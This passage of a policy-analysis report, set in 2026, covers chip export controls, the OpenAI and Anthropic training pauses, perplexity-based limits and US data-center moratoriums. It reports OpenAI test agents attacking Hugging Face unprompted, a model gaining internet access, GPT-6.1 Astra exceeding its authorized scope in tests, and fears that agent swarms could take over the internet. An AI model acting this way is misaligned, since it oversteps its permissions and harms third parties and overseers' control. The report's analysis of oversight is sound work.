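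Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. A general comparison also suggests a small gap. The anonymous website *US vs China* cites a Stanford finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 in 2023. The comparison uses a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, so it may miss differences on hard tasks. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

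A small gap between Chinese developers and the leader doesn't show that the controls have failed, since nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of the leader's training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the developer reaches the leader's present level in about 1.8 years (ln 7 / ln 3). If it falls 60-fold a year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates for followers, reaching that level takes less than six months. The observed gap could therefore reflect a severe shortage of compute and fast copying, or a mild shortage and slower copying.

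Controls also take years to affect models, because developers can keep using chips they bought earlier. Benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. A Chinese company with a model as good as a competitor's but a tenth of the chips could serve about a tenth as many customers or run a tenth as many automated researchers.

### Arguments over the controls

Supporters argue that governments can restrict compute more easily than any other input to AI, since chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Critics answer that smugglers get around the rules. The smuggling estimates partly support the critics, but smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In the earlier example of a builder with $1 million, paying double adds almost six months to the 4.8-year wait. Smugglers also can't easily supply a single site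 with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the controls hinder the largest training runs most.

Another objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end American leverage. Tao quotes Chinese analysts who expect tighter rules to speed up the move to domestic chips. This has already happened to some extent, but China had reasons to want its own chips anyway, and it limited H20 imports even when the United States allowed them. Controls on ASML's machines also hold back the domestic industry that the chip controls encourage. Huawei's small output supports the case for controls for now, but the critics may prove right in the long run if China solves its lithography and memory problems.

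Nvidia and the Trump administration have argued that sales to China strengthen American technology companies. Export controls do deprive those companies of Chinese revenue that could pay for research. But in 2026, buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so the controls did not necessarily reduce its total sales. The argument will be stronger if the shortage ends.

### Does rivalry make governments want more AI?

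American officials increasingly describe AI as a race. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rental rule because it would protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), an analysis from the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that China's central government has endorsed a national expansion of computing. It cites a forecast that Chinese capacity will grow 3.5-fold between mid-2025 and 2028. That is much slower than the recent growth in the world's stock of AI compute, which has been 3.3-fold every year.

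Spending is weaker evidence of rivalry than the speeches. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures cited in *US vs China*. Most of the money for American AI came from people who expected a profit, and they would probably have invested much of it even if China had no AI industry. The Chinese figure excludes state spending, where rivalry would matter most. The H200 decision also shows that a government can talk about a race and still allow chip sales to the other side.

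Rivalry may have more effect on governments' willingness to slow AI down. A government that fears losing its lead has a reason to approve data centers quickly and to resist limits on its own companies. Export controls could ease that fear by widening the lead. But if Trager and Emery-Xu's model of competing developers also holds for countries, a lead of only half a year could be more dangerous than no lead.

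## AI companies that paused their own training in 2026

AI companies, like governments, have reason to avoid slowing down because their rivals might not slow down too. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in 2026 and asked for rules that would slow the whole industry. The pauses were short and partial, but they are the best evidence so far that experience with powerful models can make companies less willing to build the next ones.

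### What each company stopped

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had taken part. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training work in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a narrower pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

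| Period | Company | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had gained internet access |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Better security and alignment |

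The second pause began after an internal research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates this to September 2, but earlier press reports put it on September 20. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, with no internet access during training. The pause therefore lasted eleven days if it began on September 20. The resumption of internal use suggests that the pause affected OpenAI's researchers more than its customers.

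OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company loses revenue by holding back a finished model, but it can still train the next one.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches human values and intentions). He says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

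Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It is withholding some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, though it released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

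### From a letter to proposed laws

Anthropic had suggested a collective slowdown in its June report on AI that builds AI. According to a summary from Fudan University, a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without making the world much safer. The leading laboratories in several countries would therefore have to stop together, and each would need a way to check on the others.

That summer, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, the letter called for preparations to slow frontier development if that became necessary. People can support such preparations without agreeing that it is time to slow down, and much of the debate over the letter was about when that time would come.

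By September, Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

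Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its promises.
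2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

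*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the most capable models. To slow them, Congress could cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or block models above a certain capability until their developers had improved safety. Amodei prefers the second option.

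### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants to slow self-improvement by having developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Safety research is exempt from both waits.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it makes research v times as fast as the previous model does, a wait of w days sets research back by

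w × (1 − 1/v) days.

| Speed-up from the new model (v) | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore slows progress only a little as long as each model is a slightly better researcher than the last, but much more if AI progress starts to speed up further progress. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. However, a developer could reduce the number of waits by training new models less often and making each one a bigger improvement.

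### Measuring models by how well they predict text

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

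They propose to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text that it hasn't seen, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the i-th token, the one that actually came next, in a text of n tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Perplexity is e raised to that power, and a lower value is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

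In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own values in a post that thezvi quotes at length. Microsoft then measured one of its models on the same texts. The table assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model |
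| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | OpenAI model that began to produce important new mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Future models, from which Pachocki expects further big changes |

The differences in perplexity look tiny next to the changes in ability that came with them. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A regulator could therefore set a limit on perplexity without knowing what a model just below it could do.

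A limit on perplexity has one large advantage over a limit on training compute. Suppose a law caps training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the amount used to train Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap two years later would be as good as one of 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations with the old methods, so a developer could train a much better model without breaking the law. A limit on perplexity would account for that improvement because perplexity is measured on the model that pre-training produces, regardless of the compute used. This advantage matters more if AI mainly speeds up research by finding more efficient methods, as one METR employee suggested in a personal comment on Pachocki's post.

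But perplexity doesn't reflect what developers do after pre-training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do far more. Most of that progress came from teaching models to reason. A developer under a strict perplexity limit could stop pre-training at the permitted value and use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning.

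Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 60 bits. If one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their errors are 2.4 and 3 bits per token. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.6 bits per byte for both. The companies would still need to agree on the texts and make sure no model had trained on them. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal also doesn't set the first limit, name who would enforce it, or specify what would happen to a company that crossed it.

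Despite these faults, publishing the numbers was useful because it gave competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood and showed outsiders that its pre-training had begun to improve quickly again after a long plateau. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. thezvi suggests that securities law may make publishing them risky until December 14, when the quiet period after Anthropic's share listing ends.

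### How much the pauses slowed progress

Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about 5 times a year. A company that stops training completely for d days therefore falls behind in compute by a factor of 5^(d/365), which is about 1.05 for eleven days and 1.2 for six weeks. By the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues use, 1.2 times the compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by a little over one point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

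The pause probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Its researchers kept running smaller experiments, and its new chips kept arriving. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it has about 17 percent more in January than it had six weeks earlier. A training run that would have taken 90 days then takes 77, which recovers almost a third of the delay. Anthropic could also keep the run at 90 days and train a better model than it would have trained in November.

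The pause is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that pace, a year with a six-week pause would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

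A six-week delay is about 2 percent of the 4.8-year wait for the builder with $1 million in the earlier example. The delay doesn't lengthen that wait if the builder wants a capability that already exists.

### Why chip purchases continued

Companies order chips and data centers years before they use them. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $900 billion, and it owes much of that whether or not it starts a training run in November. Canceling an order because of a six-week delay would make no sense, since the company would need the chips again in January.

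A company that delays a training run can also use the idle chips for safety research or to sell more access to its existing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Anthropic was renting expensive extra compute that autumn and may have welcomed the spare capacity, although there is no evidence that this influenced its decision. A training pause would reduce demand for chips only if it lasted long enough for investors to expect less revenue, and none of the pauses in 2026 was nearly that long.

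### Fear, regulation or business

OpenAI's pauses are the easiest to explain. Two of them followed incidents in which its models did things they were not supposed to do. The company also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to KSL. It may have had legal reasons to do so, but the disclosure was bad publicity for a company that sells agents. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI feared another incident, whether it worried more about the damage or the blame.

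Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because no incident forced it to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its stock market filing of October 26. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behavior. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when the security work is good enough. According to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not describe the company's own development or release timelines.

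Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that they didn't expect the delay to do much harm. Better security would also have made commercial sense, because the parameters are worth a lot to a thief.

Some critics think the real aim is regulation that favors the leading companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, repeated the charge after the second essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that only rich companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that Amodei had given no thought to how anyone would control the regulators.

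Parts of the essay fit this theory badly. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits, whereas a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. However, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal law would override state law. Amodei's position may be partly a response to criticism. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the theory, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is open and much of the public distrusts the industry.

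Anthropic's motives were most likely mixed. The six-week delay was a sacrifice, because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But it was too small a sacrifice to show how the company would act if safety required giving up a year's lead or a large part of its revenue.

### When rivals keep going

A company with a three-month lead loses almost half of it if it pauses for six weeks while its rivals continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Trager and Emery-Xu's model of competing developers, a pause that narrows the gap could make rivals less careful, because developers who are behind are tempted to take risks when the lead is small.

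Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls on chips so that American companies can slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part.

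OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. Embedded evaluators could help, because companies would be more willing to pause if someone they trusted could confirm that the others had paused too. thezvi reports that evaluators were promised employee-like access but have not received everything that implies, because companies still want to protect trade secrets. To verify a training pause, evaluators would need to see the training schedule.

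### Whether extra time would buy enough safety

A pause makes AI safer only if researchers learn something useful during it, and nobody knows how fast they would learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what this means for a government that wants to promise limits on both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to development. The delay matters because a rival could use it to take the lead.

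In the model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger in any month is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. Slowing down without learning anything would make matters worse, because the developer would take the same steps forward and spend more months running each dangerous model.

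Gan takes his main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the government can let this period last up to 30 months.

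Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits, so the developer has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If it uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months, and would still fit if safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 / 30). Below that, no policy can keep both promises.

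Gan then looks for a policy that works with productivity almost that low. The developer uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed. Its compute quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The developer keeps both promises under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

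Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over, although over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the service. No company would do this voluntarily. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

As a rough estimate from the same numbers, a developer that moved all its capability research compute to safety for six weeks at the start of the scenario would reduce later danger by about 23 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 66 percent. Anthropic moved people and some resources, not all its research compute, so the benefit would be smaller by this model. Short waits before using new models in research don't achieve much more. In Gan's scenario, a developer would have to do its research with models 21 months out of date to delay development by a year.

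These figures illustrate how the assumptions fit together and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, and many people think the danger is far lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. When he reruns the scenario with lower risks and lowers the limit in proportion, the required productivity stays the same. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules, and it replaces the rival with a fixed deadline. A real rival's speed would depend partly on what it could copy from the leader and on whether it also paused.

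## The votes against data centers in the United States in 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks and didn't stop either company from ordering chips. Running those chips requires buildings, permits and electricity, which American voters and state officials began to restrict in 2026. Officials in New York and Texas paused some approvals for large data centers during the summer. In November, voters elected several governors who had promised similar pauses.

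### The pauses in New York and Texas

On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause. It covers data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. Until the state finishes studying their environmental effects, its environmental agency must set aside most applications that weren't complete by July 14, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). Hochul announced a one-year pause, but the order itself has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

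The order still allows many projects. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it doesn't affect local permits. Davis Polk (2026) notes that a project can also go ahead if it needs only routine state approvals, which involve no judgment by officials. Sites under the 50-megawatt limit can proceed too. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 50 megawatts would run about 36,000 of them. The builder in the earlier example, whose $1 million buys 38, would be far below the limit.

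Texas matters far more because companies plan to build so much there. Its governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, but on August 3 rural opposition led him to order an audit of data centers waiting for a grid connection. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, then stopped approving power for new data centers of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT had finished its review. The agency's filing system still approved some permits automatically. After two advocacy groups noticed, the agency suspended 17 approvals and began to require paper applications (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

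Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift his pause as soon as the vote was over. Ten days after the election, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had collected the information it needed, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first went to a gas power plant for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center in the Rio Grande Valley.

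However, only the permit pause has ended. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had resumed approving power for large data centers. ERCOT must file its findings by December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Until then, a project can get environmental permits but still lack permission to draw power from the grid.

### What voters decided in November

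The new governors of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico campaigned on stopping or pausing data center construction, and those of New York and Oregon promised to extend pauses already in place (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*). Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41 percent of the national total, including 88.4 gigawatts in Texas. Another 18 percent is in states where the winner wants to change tax breaks or other rules. Candidates who backed a pause lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama.

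Voters also decided at least 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, according to The National. Data centers lost nearly everywhere, although counts of the results differ. The election site Ballotpedia says opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41, Cleanview counted at least 36 wins from unofficial returns, and Bloomberg Economics listed 46 measures as approved or on track to pass, at least 17 of them outright bans on large data centers. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67 percent of voters backed a charter amendment aimed at a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus. Voters there also removed the mayor and two other commissioners. Among projects with a reported size, the local measures directly affect less than 2 gigawatts, so their main effect may be on officials elsewhere who want to stay in office.

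No single office can stop data centers completely:

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Pause state permits, replace earlier orders, nominate regulators | Needs the legislature to end tax breaks or write lasting rules |
| State legislature | Pass a moratorium, end tax breaks | The two chambers may disagree, or the governor may veto the bill, as Maine's did in the spring |
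| Utility regulators | Set the terms for electricity and grid connections | Don't control local zoning |
| Local voters and councils | Ban, cap or pause data centers in their area | Have no say over the next town, and often none over power plants |
| Congress | Pass national limits | President Trump can veto them |

Hinojosa takes office on January 19. She can then replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the two agencies involved, but new laws must pass the state senate, where Republicans hold 19 of 31 seats. Bills that pass in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 2027. Agreement is possible on at least one point, because 23 senators already support ending the sales tax exemption for data centers. In Ohio, governor-elect Amy Acton hasn't said whether she would impose her moratorium by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature.

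The promises are also narrower than they sounded in some headlines. Most of the winning candidates want a pause only until new rules exist. Hinojosa has said hers would apply to new permits, so projects that already have permits could continue.

### Why planned capacity overstates what will be built

Cleanview's figures imply that developers are planning about 387 gigawatts of data centers nationwide. They started construction on 38 gigawatts in the past twelve months, twice as much as in the year before. Even at that record pace, they would need about ten years to start construction on everything they have planned.

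A developer can announce a project, or request power in several places, before deciding where or whether to build. In August, the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that the research firm Modo Energy counts 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas, 4.6 with permits, and 90 that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies.

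Construction is a better measure because foundations and steel cost money. Cleanview (2026) uses satellite images to record when each building goes up. It counts 58 gigawatts of US capacity under construction, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. Other counts are narrower. The real estate firm CBRE found about 7.5 gigawatts under construction in eight major North American markets in the first half of 2026, according to *Democratic blue wave will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

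Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of data centers in the third quarter, down from 11.7 in the second. They started 65 buildings instead of 96, and the average size was about the same. Starts rebounded to 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest month on record, which makes it hard to blame the pauses for the drop. Three buildings made up more than a third of the October total, and one of them was in Abilene, Texas, where both of Abbott's pauses were still in force. When single buildings are this large, a delay of a few weeks can change a whole quarter's figure. These figures all predate the election, so they cannot show its effect.

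### How much a year's pause would delay

For a rough estimate, we can assume that the nine states account for 41 percent of construction starts, as they do of planned capacity, and that all of them stop new construction for a year. At 38 gigawatts of starts a year nationwide, that would delay 15.6 gigawatts, or about 13 percent of the 123 gigawatts operating or under construction in the country. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the pause and the share of projects that move to other states or countries.

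| Length of pause | Projects that move elsewhere | Capacity delayed (gigawatts) | Share of capacity operating or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half | 3.9 | 3% |
| 1 year | Half | 7.8 | 6% |
| 1 year | None | 15.6 | 13% |
| 2 years | None | 31.2 | 25% |

These figures are illustrative. They could be too low, because the nine states may have more than 41 percent of the projects that are close to construction. Texas has 23 percent of planned capacity but nearly 30 percent of the capacity due to open in 2028, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in the Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. But a complete stop is unlikely, because projects that already have permits will mostly continue, and developers who expect a pause in January have good reason to start building in December.

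A pause in 2027 would take time to affect the supply of compute, because data centers open about two years after the decision to build them. If supply then ended up 13 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the elasticity of demand was −1, renting a chip would cost about 15 percent more. That would add around five weeks to the 4.8-year wait of the builder with $1 million. With an elasticity of −0.5, the wait would grow by about ten weeks. Both delays are probably overestimates, because the rest of the world would keep building and owners could put newer chips into existing data centers.

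The largest AI developers have more at stake. All of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states whose new governors backed a pause during the campaign. Most of its Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is already under construction, but the gas plants that would power it still lack an air permit, and governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to hold any new permits to much stricter standards. On election night, a county board in Georgia postponed its decision on a 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI site. A pause could make compute scarcer. It could also leave more of it with established owners, because companies whose buildings are already going up would gain an advantage over rivals that still need permits.

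### Electricity bills, water or fear of AI

Public opinion turned quickly against data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a Heatmap poll in September 2025 found Americans evenly split on them, with 44 percent in favor. By March 2026, seven in ten told Gallup that they opposed building an AI data center in their area. Differences in question wording may account for part of the change. In New York, InfoCom's *Νέα Υόρκη* (2026) reports that a Siena poll in June found 46 percent in favor of a one-year pause on permits and 21 percent against, with the remaining third having no clear view.

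These totals are weak evidence of why people voted as they did. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so a voter worried about losing a job to AI and one worried about a data center drying up their well could have given the same answer. The cost of living, groceries and health care were also among the biggest issues, so the vote wasn't mainly about data centers.

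The winning candidates' promises are more informative. Acton wants developers to pay all their utility costs, bring their own energy and use union labor. Hinojosa wants to protect household bills, end subsidies and give communities a say in where data centers go. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, wants time to study the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment. None of these demands would limit what AI can do or protect anyone whose job it might take. Residents also complained about noise, water use and pollution from gas generators, often for buildings that employ few people once they are finished. That last complaint is about how little the town gets in return rather than a fear that AI will replace workers.

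The timing also suggests that fear of AI wasn't the main cause. Gallup found strong opposition in March, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and long before Amodei called for a slowdown. Fear may still have added to the opposition. Someone who dislikes AI has a better chance of stopping a data center by asking a zoning board about its water supply than by telling the board that AI is dangerous.

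US residential electricity prices rose 7 percent in 2025, and customers in 46 states paid more than the year before, according to S&P Global. Data centers can't explain the whole increase, because in some of the states where prices rose most, the planned data centers had not yet been built. But a new data center can raise bills by adding to the cost of the grid. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines and power plants to serve a data center and recovers the money from 2 million households over 20 years, each household, including those that never use AI, pays $25 a year before interest.

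What could end the opposition depends on people's motive for it. Developers can respond to local complaints by paying for the grid, using less water or choosing a site farther from houses. Hinojosa's position allows for this kind of bargain. She told CNN that she didn't hate data centers themselves, then said, "I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas." If people objected to AI itself, no payment would end their opposition, and each more capable model might make them angrier.

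But even opposition over bills could grow as AI improves, because better AI brings in more customers, and serving them takes more data centers and more electricity. The people fighting a data center may also use AI every day and want it to get better, so their votes are weak evidence that the public has become less willing to see powerful AI built. The votes do show that people may refuse to live next to a data center. This refusal crosses party lines. John Hall, who runs a research center in Houston and has worked on water and environmental issues since 1983, told Texas Public Radio (*Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026) that he had never seen such bipartisan concern.

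### What developers can offer

The industry argues that a pause only sends the benefits elsewhere. Jay Neveloff, a real estate lawyer at HSF Kramer, said in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) that everyone who uses AI depends on data centers, that states can deal with safety concerns without a moratorium, and that any state standing in the way will be left behind. He is right that a state can set conditions without stopping construction. The promise of jobs is less persuasive, because most of the jobs end when the building is complete. Texas also gives up some of the tax revenue through its exemption.

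Developers can probably afford to pay much more than they have so far. New York has suggested that they contribute $1 million per megawatt to the communities that host their data centers. At Huang's upper estimate of $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI data center, or $50 million per megawatt, the contribution would add about 2 percent to the cost. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them to the grid. Before the election, analysts at the bank Jefferies expected tighter rules in Texas to raise costs more than they restricted construction.

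Many developers plan to build gas plants on site, which avoids the long wait for a grid connection and could spare other customers the cost. About 56 gigawatts of the planned capacity in the nine states includes such plants, with 45 gigawatts in Texas. But each plant needs an air permit, which a governor's appointees can often delay, and neighbors complain about the noise and pollution. In Ashville, Ohio, about 82 percent of voters rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX. A state board decides whether the company can build its 800-megawatt gas plant there, so the village could lose the deal and still get the plant.

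### Moving the projects elsewhere

Developers can also move projects to other states. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimated that Hinojosa's win put about 13 gigawatts of projects in Texas at immediate risk. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. Projects with neither would probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma "or nowhere". They are the easiest to move because their developers have spent the least on them. West Virginia and Utah could also attract some projects. The largest building to start construction in October was a 720-megawatt one in West Virginia, which Nscale is building for Anthropic. Moving helps only if the new state has spare electricity and a friendlier public, and the local votes suggest that a friendlier public may be hard to find.

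Google's planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia gives a sense of how much other countries could absorb. Google announced it just after the election, although Cleanview calls the timing a coincidence. If all of the money went into AI data centers at Huang's price, it would pay for about 0.3 gigawatts. In the estimate where half the projects move, other countries would have to host 7.8 gigawatts, 26 times as much. Google has an advantage in Malaysia because the new export rule favors companies based in the United States. A permanent American ban would make such investments more attractive, but during a one-year pause, companies may finish sooner by waiting than by starting again in another country.

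## Proposals for stopping later builders once powerful AI exists

A state that bans data centers can't stop a neighboring state from building them, and a company that pauses can't make its rivals pause. Some people expect the first powerful AI to change this by giving its owners, or governments alarmed by it, the means to stop everyone else. If they are right, falling costs won't spread the ability to build powerful AI after all. There are four main proposals:

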